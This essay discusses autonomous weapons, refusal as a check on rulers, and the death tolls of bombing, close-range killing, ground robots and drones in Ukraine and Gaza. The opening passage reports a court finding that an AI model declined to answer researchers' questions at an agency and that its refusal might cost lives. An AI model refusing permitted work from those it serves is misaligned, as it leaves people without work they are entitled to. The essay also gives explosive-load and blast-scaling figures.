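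Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court found it reasonable to fear deaths if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The government had shown that Claude declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The court also relied on Anthropic's power to influence the model through training and, in theory, updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

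This second worry is a version of the shared fault, since one company could alter the software that many units depend on. The worry about refusal is harder to reconcile with the safeguard argument, in which people's ability to say no is valuable. A refusal can save a crowd of protesters, but it can also get soldiers killed if they were relying on a missile defence. Anyone who wants refusal as a check has to say who should be able to refuse, and when.

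Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The court had announced no decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to the rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). That same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). As in Beijing, one refusal has little effect when others are willing to take over, and Michael said that Google, OpenAI and xAI had meanwhile accepted the department's terms.

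### Remote operators, testing and lawless governments

Critics of the safeguard argument can point out that remotely operated robots keep soldiers out of danger without removing the check, since a thousand robots still need about a thousand drivers, any of whom can refuse to fire. This is a good reason to prefer remotely operated robots to autonomous ones, but a ruler could weaken the check by choosing the drivers. Suppose only 5% of an army of 100,000 would fire on a crowd. Those 5,000 soldiers are scattered among comrades who might stop them. If the ruler can identify them, he can put 1,000 of them in one building and have them drive robots in every city. The Petrograd demonstrators could plead with the soldiers in front of them, but a driver 500 km away can mute the sound. If he refuses to fire, a supervisor can give his robot to someone else within seconds.

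Testing and command responsibility already constrain armies. Engineers test weapons, military lawyers review them, and a court can convict a commander who orders a crime or fails to prevent one. These safeguards deal reasonably well with ordinary faults and careless officers. They are less effective against a shared fault that might not appear for 50 years, and command responsibility works only if a court is willing to try the commander.

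An army can also relax its own rules. In the January memo, Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and he set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The memo never mentions the rule that operators must be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, so Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) overstates the change when it claims that the memo "apparently removed" that rule. But the rule comes from department policy, not statute, so the board may be able to waive it.

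The last reply is that a government willing to ignore the law is dangerous with any weapon. Dyer needed only 50 rifles, and a ruler with loyal pilots can bomb a rebellious city. Robots would matter most where troops would have refused to fire, as in Petrograd and Manila, and would add little elsewhere. A ruler can't always tell beforehand whether his troops will fire.

A treaty might not stop such a ruler from using robots, though it could make them harder for him to buy. It could do more to restrain governments that obey the law today. If one of them builds an autonomous army, whoever takes power next will inherit it. By then, the soldiers who would have refused that person's orders may have lost their jobs.

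## How deadly bombardment has been, and how it compares with killing at close range

A ruler whose soldiers might refuse to shoot people can sometimes bomb those people instead, and an army that doesn't want to bomb a town can send in infantry. Ground robots would add a third way to kill, so it helps to know how many people the first two have killed and why.

Early supporters of bombing expected it to save lives. In 1921 the Italian general Giulio Douhet argued that air attacks on cities would be "more humane than wars in the past". Others who shared his view expected such attacks to end wars quickly by moving the fighting from the trenches to civilians. *The Sort of War They Deserve* (Banta, 2018) compares these arguments with today's debate about military robots. The supporters of bombing could point to the millions who had died in the trenches, but they had very little experience of bombed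 cities to check their forecast against, far less than was available twenty years later.

### Germany and Japan in the Second World War

These are rough ranges for deaths from conventional bombing, without the atomic bombs.

| Bombing | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| Germany, whole war | 300,000 to 600,000 |
| Hamburg, July and August 1943 | 34,000 to 43,000 |
| Dresden, February 1945 | 18,000 to 25,000 |
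| Japan, whole war | 210,000 to nearly 800,000 |
| Tokyo, night of 9 March 1945 | 80,000 to over 100,000 |

The low figure for Germany comes from the US Strategic Bombing Survey, a government study from the end of the war, which estimated that the bombing killed some 300,000 civilians and wounded 780,000. Bombs destroyed or badly damaged 3.6 million homes, about a fifth of the total, and left 7.5 million people homeless. The historian Richard Overy later put the deaths at about 350,000, and West Germany's statistical office put them at nearly 600,000.

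Estimates for Japan vary even more. The survey's summary report on the Pacific war gave about 330,000 civilian deaths, including those from the atomic bombs. Another branch of the survey estimated 900,000 by questioning a sample of the population. The survey attributed roughly 105,000 to 120,000 deaths to the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which leaves at least 210,000 for ordinary bombs. Later estimates of deaths from the two atomic bombs by the end of 1945 go up to about 210,000.

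Death tolls can also be wrong by a factor of ten or more for political reasons. Claims about Dresden used to range from 35,000 to half a million, according to The Local's *Historians lower death toll in Dresden bombing* (2008), and neo-Nazis still use the raids for propaganda. The 35,000 figure was communist East Germany's, and DW traces it to a 1955 book by a party official. The city later appointed a commission of historians, which collected almost 60,000 records from archives, cemeteries, register offices and courts, according to the City of Dresden, though several records often referred to the same person. In 2008 the commission announced that it had established 18,000 deaths and assumed a maximum of 25,000.

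### More bombs didn't always mean more deaths

Deaths were not even roughly proportional to the weight of the bombs, which suggests that explosive power was not what mattered most. The table divides the lower death estimates by the weight of bombs that fell on each country, as given in the survey. The last row uses the official count for Tokyo.

| | Tons of bombs | Deaths | Deaths per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
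| Germany, whole war | 1,360,000 | 300,000 | 0.2 |
| Japan, whole war, without the atomic bombs | 160,800 | 210,000 | 1.3 |
| Tokyo, one night | 1,665 | 84,000 | 50 |

Japan received about an eighth as many tons of bombs as Germany, but each ton killed about six times as many people in Japan. The death tolls are uncertain, but even with the highest estimate for Germany and the lowest for Japan, each ton killed three times as many people in Japan.

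The Tokyo raid used about 1% of the tonnage dropped on Japan but caused about two-fifths of the deaths in the survey's lower estimate. Its 279 bombers carried mostly incendiaries, which start fires and contain little explosive. They attacked at night, in a strong wind, and hit one of the most crowded districts in the world, where most houses were made of wood and paper. People had few good shelters, and the fire brigades couldn't cope.

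Fire also caused most of the deaths in Hamburg. On the night of 27 July 1943, thousands of fires merged into a firestorm. Many people died from heat and carbon monoxide in their cellars, which protect people well from shells but could be the worst place to stay in a firestorm.

The comparison between the countries is imperfect because much of the tonnage in Germany fell on railways, oil plants and open fields. But this is also a reason not to treat explosive weight as a measure of danger, since a ton of bombs on a railway yard would usually kill fewer people than a ton of incendiaries on a wooden suburb.

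### Artillery, and NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia

Artillery has probably killed many more soldiers than aircraft have. In a British sample of more than 200,000 wounds from the First World War, shells and mortar bombs caused about 59% and bullets about 39%. The sample leaves out men who died before they reached a doctor, so each weapon's share of deaths may have been different. In the Second World War, shells, mortar bombs, grenades and aircraft bombs together caused about three-quarters of British casualties, but artillery's share of that figure is uncertain.

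About 9 to 10 million soldiers died in the First World War, roughly two-thirds of them in combat. If shells caused only half of the combat deaths, artillery killed about 3 million men, at least five times as many people as the bombing of Germany did later. The armies fired more than a billion shells, or several hundred for every man killed by artillery. Soldiers in trenches were hard to hit, even though the gunners knew where the trenches were.

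NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia is near the other extreme. In 78 days, aircraft released about 23,000 bombs and missiles, many of them guided. Human Rights Watch counted about 500 civilian deaths in 90 incidents. The Humanitarian Law Center in Belgrade later listed 754 dead by name, 454 civilians and 300 soldiers or other fighters. Yugoslav officials claimed at least 1,200 civilian deaths. By the Humanitarian Law Center's count, the total death toll was low, at about one person for every 30 bombs or missiles, but the civilian share was fairly high, at 60%.

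Whether a ground robot would be less deadly than bombing depends on which bombing it replaces. A robot that killed 300 people over a whole war would kill far fewer than the bombers over Tokyo did, but if it replaced one of NATO's attacks on an empty bridge at night, it might not save anybody.

### Explosives in towns today

The British charity Action on Armed Violence (2026) counts the casualties of explosive weapons that English-language media report. For 2025 it recorded 7,792 incidents worldwide, which killed or injured 49,814 people. Of those people, 45,362 were civilians, 17,614 of whom died. Air-launched weapons caused 62% of the civilian casualties, and ground-launched weapons such as artillery caused 22%.

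The real numbers are surely higher, since English-language newspapers miss many attacks. The Explosive Weapons Monitor, a separate project by campaign groups, reports more than 22,600 civilian deaths for the same year, over a quarter more.

Civilians made up 96% of the casualties from explosive weapons used in towns and other populated areas, compared with 31% elsewhere. In the charity's earlier ten-year count, the figures were 91% in cities and 25% in less populated areas, according to Airwars' *90 percent of victims of explosive weapons in cities are civilians* (2021). Attackers may use somewhat different weapons in towns, but most of the difference is probably because towns have far more civilians.

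The often-repeated figure of 90% is the civilian share of people killed or injured by explosives in towns, though it is often taken to be the civilian share of everyone killed by explosives in war. Over the whole ten years, in towns and elsewhere, civilians were 84% of the injured but 60% of the dead, according to figures in Common Dreams (2021). Even the 84% may be too high, because armed groups treat their own wounded and don't talk about it, so reporters may be less likely to hear about a wounded fighter than a dead one.

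### Iraq, weapon by weapon

Counts that cover only explosive weapons can't show how they compare with rifles. Hicks, Dardagan and colleagues (2009) compared both in *The Weapons That Kill Civilians*, a New England Journal of Medicine study of the first five years of the Iraq war, from March 2003 to March 2008.

Their data came from Iraq Body Count, a non-profit group that collects media reports of violent civilian deaths and supplements them with hospital and morgue records. The group recorded 91,358 deaths for the period. The researchers excluded 20,850 because hospitals and morgues had reported only totals, and another 10,027 because they happened during long stretches of fighting, such as the invasion and the two sieges of Fallujah. That left 60,481 deaths in 14,196 events. Each event happened in one identifiable place, lasted no more than two calendar dates and killed at least one civilian,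 a category that includes ordinary police officers.

*Violent Deaths of Iraqi Civilians, 2003–2008* (Hicks, Dardagan and colleagues, 2011) divides the same deaths by who caused them: the US-led Coalition, insurgents attacking the Coalition and its Iraqi allies, or unidentified people attacking civilians. The table combines the three groups and leaves out about 2,200 deaths from crossfire and other causes.

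| Method | Civilian deaths | Share of all deaths | Deaths per event | Women and children among the dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution after capture | 19,691 | 33% | 7 | 6% |
| Gunfire, without executions | 10,599 | 18% | 2 | 13% |
| Suicide bomb | 8,696 | 14% | 12 | 21% |
| Car bomb without a suicide bomber | 5,360 | 9% | 6 | 43% |
| Roadside bomb | 2,854 | 5% | 2 | 19% |
| Air attack without ground fire | 2,384 | 4% | 9 | 69% |
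| Mortar | 2,071 | 3% | 3 | 68% |

The last column covers only the minority of victims whose age and sex the reports gave. For executions, an "event" is the discovery of bodies, because the killers usually hid the killing itself.

Iraq Body Count's *The Weapons That Kill Civilians* (2009) reports that captors with guns killed far more civilians in Iraq than aircraft did. Nearly a third of the bodies from executions showed signs of torture. But when an air attack killed civilians, it killed many at once, with an average of 17 deaths when only bombs were used. Air attacks and mortars killed the highest proportions of women and children. Where sex or age was reported, 46% of the people killed in air attacks were female and 39% were children, compared with 11% and 9% for all weapons.

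Those figures understate the importance of air attacks, because the study excluded most of the heaviest bombing. It left out civilians who died in long battles or appear only in aggregate reports. They were about 65% of those killed by the Coalition, compared with 35% of those killed by unidentified attackers. But even if all 11,516 civilians the Coalition killed over the five years, including those in long battles, had died in air attacks, executions would still have killed many more people.

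The average of 17 covers only bombings that killed at least one civilian, so it leaves out bombs that hit empty buildings or killed only fighters. Most bombs dropped from aircraft may have killed no civilians. The average also comes from just 28 events, because reports often didn't say whether an aircraft had used bombs or missiles. Reporters are more likely to miss a small shooting than a bomb in a market, so the real share of gunfire may be higher than the table shows.

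### Suicide bombers and death squads

Suicide bombings come close to testing the effect of intent, because the weapon stays much the same while the target changes. Bombers who attacked civilians killed an average of 19 civilians per event, compared with eight for those who attacked Coalition targets, including Iraqi police checkpoints. They killed more than twice as many by choosing targets such as markets instead of checkpoints, without needing larger bombs.

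Bombers on foot also killed about as many civilians per event as an aerial bomb did, with much less explosive. A person can carry perhaps 10 kg under a coat, while even a 500-pound aircraft bomb contains nearly 90 kg. A smaller charge covers less ground, but it doesn't need to cover much if the bomber can walk into a crowd. Hicks and colleagues describe the bomber on foot as a precision weapon, a "close-quarters 'smart bomb'". They say the victims die because the bomber either aims at civilians or doesn't care about them.

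Executions are more precise still. The killers have their victim in front of them and usually know who he is, and 94% of their identifiable victims were men. Executions in Iraq were nearly always war crimes, yet they would rank as the most humane method of killing there if we judged only by the share of women and children among the dead. A low share can mean that an attacker is sparing civilians, but it can also mean that he is targeting civilian men.

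Even with the same rifles, women and children made up 31% of the identifiable civilians killed by Coalition gunfire and only 2% of those killed by insurgents' gunfire in attacks on military targets. Hicks and colleagues point out that Coalition soldiers wore uniforms and were easy to tell from civilians, while the insurgents looked like civilians and often fought from among them. The difference therefore doesn't show that the insurgents were more careful.

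John Sloboda, one of the researchers, expected the patterns in Iraq to appear wherever armies use the same weapons. A study of Syria described by Medical Xpress (2015) partly supports him. Explosive weapons were the most likely cause of death for children, while men were more likely to die in shootings and executions. But the total number of people each weapon kills depends on who has aircraft, who controls the streets and what they are trying to do there.

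### Rwanda and the mass shootings in the Soviet Union

The deadliest killing at close range has been faster than most bombing campaigns. In Rwanda, between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists in the government, army and militias organised the killing of at least 500,000 people, most of them Tutsi, and many estimates are around 800,000. That is an average of 5,000 to 8,000 deaths a day for 100 days. A later government census attributed about 38% of the deaths to machetes, 17% to clubs and only 15% to firearms.

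The killers could find their victims easily. Identity cards stated whether someone was Hutu or Tutsi, and men at roadblocks checked them. In the villages, people already knew who was Tutsi. Officials encouraged Tutsi to gather in churches, schools and stadiums, where attackers then surrounded them.

Better weapons mattered most where the victims could resist. In the hills of Bisesero, thousands of Tutsi held off their attackers for weeks with stones and spears, but lost when soldiers and militiamen arrived in mid-May with guns and grenades. Elsewhere, too, soldiers often broke resistance with firearms before crowds attacked with machetes, so the census figures understate how much guns contributed to the killing.

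The political scientist Scott Straus estimates that between 175,000 and 210,000 people took part in the Rwandan genocide, so each of them killed perhaps two to five people on average. The 279 bombers that burned Tokyo carried about 3,000 men, or one for every 30 or so people who died. This supports the argument that a shortage of willing people can limit killing by hand much more than it limits bombing, although the organisers in Rwanda had no such shortage.

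From June 1941, SS and police units in the occupied Soviet Union, with help from the German army and local auxiliaries, shot Jews in ravines, forests and anti-tank ditches. Historians estimate that these shootings, along with gas vans, killed between 1.5 and 2 million Jews. Karl Jäger, who commanded a unit of about 140 men in Lithuania, reported 137,346 killings by 1 December 1941, including some 4,000 from before his unit took over. Lithuanian auxiliaries did much of the shooting, and the weapons were rifles, pistols and machine guns. Jäger's total for five months is higher than most estimates for the Tokyo raid.

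At Babi Yar, a ravine in Kyiv, one German unit and the police battalions with it reported shooting 33,771 Jews on 29 and 30 September 1941. That is probably more people than the bombing of Dresden killed. Posters had ordered the city's Jews to assemble with their documents, money and warm clothes, and many believed the Germans would resettle them.

The shootings also provide some evidence about reluctance to kill at close range. SS leaders introduced gas vans in late 1941 partly because they worried about the strain on the men who had to shoot women and children. But the men's reluctance had not stopped them from shooting hundreds of thousands of people by then, and the shootings continued afterwards.

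### What the attacker wants and whom he can reach

In each of these cases the attackers wanted to kill a whole group of people and controlled the place where those people lived. When both conditions hold, the quality of the weapon makes little difference, and even machetes are enough.

Bosnia shows how much access to victims can matter when the army is the same. Bosnian Serb forces besieged Sarajevo for nearly four years, shelling the city and shooting at people in its streets, but never captured it. About 5,000 civilians died. In July 1995 the same army took Srebrenica, a much smaller place, and killed about 8,000 Bosniak men and boys, most of them within days. The army's aims may also have differed, since in Sarajevo it was mainly trying to terrorise and wear down the city, whereas at Srebrenica it set out to kill the men it had captured.

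Similarly, in Kosovo in 1999, Serbian forces on the ground killed roughly 10,000 Kosovo Albanians, while NATO aircraft killed several hundred people across Yugoslavia. NATO had far more destructive weapons, but it was mostly trying to destroy military equipment and infrastructure, and it often called off attacks when civilians were too close. Some Serbian units, by contrast, were killing villagers on purpose.

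Weapons still matter. Air attacks and mortars in Iraq killed unusually high proportions of women and children, and a few thousand airmen needed incendiaries to kill 80,000 people in one night. Bombs are most useful to attackers who can't reach their victims on the ground, because they can kill people in a city without entering it. Rifles and machetes require attackers to get close to their victims, but leave them free to choose whom to kill, for better or worse.

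This is also why the Iraqi table doesn't rank weapons by how dangerous they are. Death squads used pistols because they could already move around Baghdad and seize people, and the Coalition used aircraft partly because its enemies held ground that its troops didn't. If the death squads had used bombers instead of pistols, they would probably have killed different people, including many more women and children, but nobody knows whether they would have killed more people in total.

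The same problem means we can't add ground robots to the table. If the Coalition had sent a robot with a rifle instead of dropping a bomb, the proportion of women and children among the dead might have been much lower. If a death squad used the same robot, it might change almost nothing, or it might let the squad work in districts where armed residents had kept it out. The table would have to list both robots as the same weapon. Apart from some mines and booby traps, a person also aimed or placed nearly every weapon in these wars at a target someone had chosen, so the death tolls give almost no information about what happens when software chooses the target.

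The nearest precedent for a ground robot that carries explosives may be the suicide bomber on foot. He can take a fairly small charge to a particular crowd, in a district his own side doesn't control, and change his mind on the way. But for each attack, his organisation has to find another person who is willing to die. A robot would remove that need, but it would also lose the bomber's main advantage of looking like everyone else in the crowd until he sets off the bomb.

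## What ground robots and small drones have done in Ukraine and Gaza

Ukrainian soldiers now drive robots loaded with explosives into Russian positions and detonate the explosives there. They also use robots armed with machine guns and grenade launchers. No earlier war has involved nearly as many armed ground robots, so Ukraine is the best place to see what they do. But most of the evidence comes from the units that use them, and those units also use videos of their successes to recruit and raise money.

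### Assaults without infantry

Russian troops used tracked robots with automatic grenade launchers to support an assault near Avdiivka in March 2024, according to the Ukrainian magazine Focus. Nine months later, Volodymyr Dehtiarov, a spokesman for Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade, claimed on television that the brigade had attacked Russian positions using only machines. He said it had used "dozens of units of robotic and unmanned equipment" near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv. These included ground robots with machine guns and small drones that explode on impact, according to the Kyiv Independent's *For first time, Ukraine attacks Russian positions using solely ground, FPV drones* (2024).

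Dehtiarov called the attack a success but didn't say when it took place. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Conducts Attack with Solely UGVs and FPV Drones* adds that some of the machines laid and cleared mines and that the attack destroyed the Russian positions. It cites the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, but Dehtiarov is the only named witness in either article, so the Kyiv Post article doesn't independently confirm the first. His "dozens" included flying drones, so there could have been few ground robots.

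In the summer of 2025, two Russian soldiers surrendered to ground robots and drones whose operator was miles away, according to Mykola Zinkevych, who commands the robot unit of Ukraine's Third Separate Assault Brigade. He told Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, in *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, a 2026 CNN report, that his unit took the position "without a single shot being fired". But the brigade announced at the time that one robot had blown up the entrance to the Russians' dugout, and that the survivors gave up when a second robot approached.

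CNN found it hard to corroborate Zinkevych's claim that this was the first operation of its kind. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in April 2026 that Ukraine had captured a position and prisoners using only uncrewed machines "for the first time in the history of this war", according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *Imagini în premieră*. He may have meant the same operation.

If the brigade's account is accurate, the robots gave the Russians time to surrender and let an operator see and accept it, which a bomb would not have done. But the operator was controlling the robots, so the case doesn't show whether software would have recognised the surrender. Units also publicise successes like this one, so we are less likely to hear about people who tried to surrender to a robot and died.

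Late in 2025, the Third Army Corps, which includes the brigade, said that a single robot with a machine gun had held off a Russian advance for 45 days. It needed light maintenance, and someone had to recharge it or change its battery every two days. Kottasová and colleagues don't say how many people the robot shot or how often the Russians attacked it, so it may have held the position simply because few people tried to take it. Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told CNN that ground robots would probably struggle to hold territory, and compared using them alone to using tanks without infantry.

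The evidence for a later attack is slightly better. In July 2026, Ukraine's 33rd Separate Assault Regiment published video of robots firing heavy machine guns at Russian positions. The commander of its drone battalion said all the robots returned, and that the Russians reported machine-gun fire over the radio without realising it came from robots. One Russian soldier tried to shelter in a building, but a flying drone hit him. According to Antena 3, Russia's defence ministry also reported that two Ukrainian robots with machine guns had fought near Orihiv, in the Zaporizhzhia region. The two sides may be describing the same attack, but only the Ukrainians have described how it went.

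### Supply runs and attacks

Ukraine's defence ministry publishes monthly counts of ground robot missions. The count rose from 7,511 in January 2026 to 9,072 in March and 25,143 in August, according to *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* from UNITED24 Media, an outlet backed by the Ukrainian government. The total for January to August was 111,377.

Very few of these missions were attacks. Most robots carried ammunition, food and water to the front or brought wounded soldiers back. UNITED24 Media says Ukrainian soldiers have carried out "dozens" of assault missions with robots. If that means fewer than 100, then fewer than one in a thousand missions were assaults, even if all the assaults took place in those eight months.

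Other reports describe the counts differently. Zelensky said in spring 2026 that drones and robots had completed more than 22,000 missions in three months, each in place of a soldier. He was probably using a version of the ministry's count, which recorded a similar 24,543 robot missions for January to March. *28 robots for an assault?* (2026), from the Polish defence site Defence24, reports that the ministry had recorded nearly 168,000 missions by 19 October and calls all of them logistical. Whether or not the count includes a few assaults, nobody can use it to work out how many people a robot kills per attack.

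People drive nearly all these robots remotely, and an operator decides when an armed one fires. A robot that takes water to a trench under shellfire may save the life of the soldier who would have carried it, but we can learn little from such deliveries about how armed robots would affect civilians.

### Twenty-eight robots near Lyman

On 1 November 2026, a pro-Russian blogger circulated footage of what may have been the largest robot attack of the war. Russian sources said Ukraine's Third Army Corps had sent 28 ground robots against their positions near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine. Eighteen each carried two single-shot grenade launchers, two had automatic grenade launchers, and eight carried explosives. The Russians said they spotted the robots and stopped them with small drones, some of which exploded on impact while others dropped munitions. As of 6 November, the Ukrainian command had not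 confirmed the attack, according to Defence24.

Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, treats the attack as confirmed and places it near a village in the north of the Kharkiv region on or shortly before 30 October. A Ukrainian website cited by Defence24 dates it to 28 October. Axe agrees that the attack apparently failed but notes that the footage doesn't show whether any robot got close enough to attack. The Russians edited and published that footage, so they could have left out any robot that did.

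The earlier calculation of how many people a robot force could kill depended on how many attacks each robot made before the army lost it. If none of the 28 robots reached a target, that number was zero, and cheaper robots would not have helped. The two robots with automatic grenade launchers might have fired before the drones reached them, since the launchers have a range of about 2,200 metres, according to the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal.

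Ukraine's purchase plans also suggest that ground robots may not last long. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the army would receive 25,000 of them in the first half of 2026. The ministry counted 66,294 missions in those six months, or about 2.7 for each new robot. An army whose robots usually survived for months wouldn't need to buy so many for so few missions, though many of the robots may have arrived late or stayed in storage, and units may not have logged every mission.

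A failed robot attack does less harm to the attacker than a failed infantry attack. Axe says some models cost only a few tens of thousands of dollars. At $20,000 each, the 28 robots would have cost $560,000, and no Ukrainian infantryman would have died. A commander who would never repeat an attack after losing 28 soldiers might well repeat this one. Axe thinks the next 28 robots could get through.

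Smaller attacks had apparently worked earlier in the year, during Operation Vivaldi. The corps says its operators fired robot-mounted grenade launchers at Russian positions, then drove the robots inside and detonated them. Large drones carried other robots over the front line and put them down behind the Russians. The corps' commander says the offensive recovered 277 square kilometres. Flying drones and electronic jamming were also important, so it's impossible to tell how much of that gain was due to the robots.

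### Vehicles as bombs in Gaza

During Vivaldi, the corps also filled old BTR-60 armoured personnel carriers with explosives and drove them remotely, according to Axe. In May 2026, another Ukrainian brigade attacked with three robots. One distracted the Russians while another took 300 kg of explosives to their shelter, according to 24 Kanal. That is ten times the robot's charge in the earlier comparison with a 2,000-pound bomb. By the cube-root rule used there, it would produce a given blast pressure over nearly 80% of the area that the bomb would.

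Israel has used even larger charges in Gaza. From 2024, and especially during its 2025 offensive in Gaza City, its army packed old M113 armoured personnel carriers with explosives, sent them unmanned into neighbourhoods and detonated them. Residents call them robots. Reuters reported in late 2025 that they carried between one and three tonnes of explosives and, together with air strikes and bulldozers, had levelled large areas of the city.

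Israel says that it destroys buildings for military reasons, for example because Hamas has put tunnels, observation posts or booby traps in them, and that it warned residents to leave. Its army told Reuters that it used engineering equipment only for essential operational purposes. Sending a vehicle without a crew also keeps Israeli soldiers away from ambushes and the explosion.

These vehicles carried between two and seven times as much explosive as a 2,000-pound bomb. By the cube-root rule, the area of dangerous blast would be 1.8 to 3.7 times as large as the bomb's, in open air and not counting fragments. The claim that a ground robot would make a smaller explosion than a bomb is therefore false for these vehicles.

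The remote operator of such a vehicle can choose the street and wait for a better moment, but can't tell from the camera whether someone is still in a back room on the third floor. Many residents had left before the demolitions, but some remained. It would be hard to establish how many people the vehicles killed, because aircraft, artillery and bulldozers were destroying buildings in the same neighbourhoods.

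The Gaza vehicles are remotely operated, so they are not evidence about what happens when software picks targets. They do show that an army can use a ground robot to destroy buildings, much as it would with bombardment. Arkin and others have argued for robots that shoot one fighter in a corridor, but those arguments don't apply to a robot that brings down the building.

### Civilians killed by short-range drones

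The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (HRMMU) publishes monthly summaries of civilian casualties, but they have no separate category for ground robots. Most of Ukraine's ground robots work close to the front line, where few civilians remain. The nearest evidence is on short-range drones, because people also operate them remotely and armies use them in very large numbers.

HRMMU's *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (2026) reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, a combined total 120% higher than in 2024. Long-range weapons (missiles and large drones that explode on impact) killed 682 and injured 4,443. For both types of weapon, about one in seven casualties died.

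The two totals are fairly close, even though a missile can carry hundreds of kilograms of explosive and a short-range drone usually carries a few. Small weapons can kill many people in total if an army uses enough of them. Two long-range attacks, on Ternopil and Kyiv, killed at least 70 people, about a tenth of all those killed by long-range weapons that year. In one of HRMMU's examples of a short-range attack, a drone hit a car carrying evacuation volunteers and killed one of them.

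The toll from short-range drones kept rising in 2026. They killed 418 civilians in the first half of the year, compared with 218 in the same period of 2025, according to Reuters' *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026). In June they caused more casualties than in any earlier month of the war, as OHCHR's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — June 2026* (2026) reports. (OHCHR is the UN human rights office, to which HRMMU belongs.)

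By October, deaths from glide bombs had overtaken them. These are winged, guided bombs that aircraft can release from far behind the front. According to HRMMU's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — October 2026* (2026), glide bombs killed 92 civilians that month, twice as many as in September. The table compares these months with December 2025, whose figures come from OHCHR's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — December 2025*.

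| Civilians killed / injured | December 2025 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles and drones | 34 / 308 | 126 / 907 | 177 / 1,108 |
| Short-range drones | 58 / 256 | 89 / 588 | 68 / 380 |
| Glide bombs and other aerial bombs | 21 / 150 | 44 / 280 | 92 / 331 |
| Artillery and rockets | 43 / 165 | 27 / 171 | not given |

In October, everything outside the table's first three rows killed 35 civilians and injured 162. That includes mines and artillery, so artillery killed at most 35. Short-range drones killed more civilians than artillery, rockets and aerial bombs combined in June, but fewer than glide bombs alone in October. From January to October 2026, all weapons together killed 2,957 civilians and injured 17,218, 63% more casualties than in the same months of 2025.

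HRMMU counts only the cases it has verified, so the true numbers are almost certainly higher, especially in places its staff can't reach. It verified 12 civilian deaths in Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine in October, while Russian officials reported at least 90 there and another 59 in Russia. HRMMU couldn't check most of those reports.

### The number of attacks is missing

These figures measure only total harm, one of the three kinds of destructiveness, and only for civilians. To compare deaths per attack, we would also need to know how often each weapon was used. Humanity & Inclusion's *Report on the use of Explosive Weapons in Populated Areas* (2026) gives one of the few such numbers, 7,987 glide bombs dropped by Russia in March 2026. If Russia dropped as many in October, it killed one civilian for roughly every 87 bombs.

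If both sides together flew 6,000 short-range drones in October, the 68 deaths would make each drone about as dangerous to civilians as a glide bomb. If they flew 60,000, each drone would be about a tenth as dangerous. The larger number is probably closer to the truth, since both armies use these drones constantly, but the casualty counts don't show how many were flown.

News reports of attacks don't solve the problem. The charity Action on Armed Violence recorded an average of 4.8 civilians killed or injured per attack in Ukraine in 2025, across all explosive weapons, according to the Italian news agency Adnkronos' *Guardian, ‘Ukrainian civilian casualties increased by 26% in 2025’* (2026). Dividing the total of 14,741 casualties by that average gives about 3,100 attacks for the year, less than half the number of glide bombs that Russia dropped in one month of 2026. The charity's count evidently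 misses most attacks, presumably including nearly all that hurt no civilians.

The civilian share of the dead is also missing, because HRMMU doesn't count dead soldiers. If short-range drones killed 20,000 soldiers in 2025 (an invented figure), civilians were less than 3% of the people they killed. Someone could then fairly call these drones some of the most discriminating weapons of the war. That low share would not make civilians safer in Kherson, where people have to check the sky for drones before they cross the street.

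### What the drone operators could see

Most short-range drones in Ukraine have cameras that send live video, which lets operators hit moving vehicles and individual people, according to HRMMU's *Deadly drones* (2025). Shells and most missiles don't have such cameras. In theory, the cameras should help operators tell civilians from soldiers, but the UN's findings suggest they often don't, according to UN News (2025).

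The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine (HRMMU) found that in some cases drone operators appeared to have attacked civilians or civilian objects on purpose, including medical staff and vehicles, according to Global Issues' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025). A separate UN commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that Russian drone attacks on civilians around Kherson amounted to crimes against humanity. Both Russia and Ukraine deny targeting civilians.

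Danielle Bell, who heads HRMMU, says in a press release that many people from towns near the front describe feeling hunted by drones while they shop, cycle or walk their dogs (HRMMU, 2026). In January she had said that short-range drones had made many areas near the front "effectively uninhabitable", because in some places it had become too dangerous to evacuate people or give them medical care. This is similar to the fear that robots could trap people indoors, although these machines fly and humans control them.

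Other deaths were probably mistakes. An operator may have only a few seconds of poor video before jamming cuts the signal, and soldiers near the front also use ordinary cars. The casualty figures don't separate mistakes from deliberate attacks on civilians, so they can't show how many lives better cameras or more careful operators would have saved.

The deliberate attacks show that precision protects civilians only if the user wants to avoid harming them. A drone operator who chases a cyclist has made the same kind of choice as a suicide bomber in Iraq who chose to attack a market. A less precise weapon might have missed the cyclist, but it might also have killed the people in the next house.

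These attacks also count against the idea that human control is enough to protect people. A person could decide what the drone hit, foresee the result and steer it away until the last few seconds, but civilians still died. A treaty requiring a human operator for every attack would not have saved them, because these attacks already had one. Attacks like these also took many operators over several years, so the need for many people's cooperation didn't prevent them.

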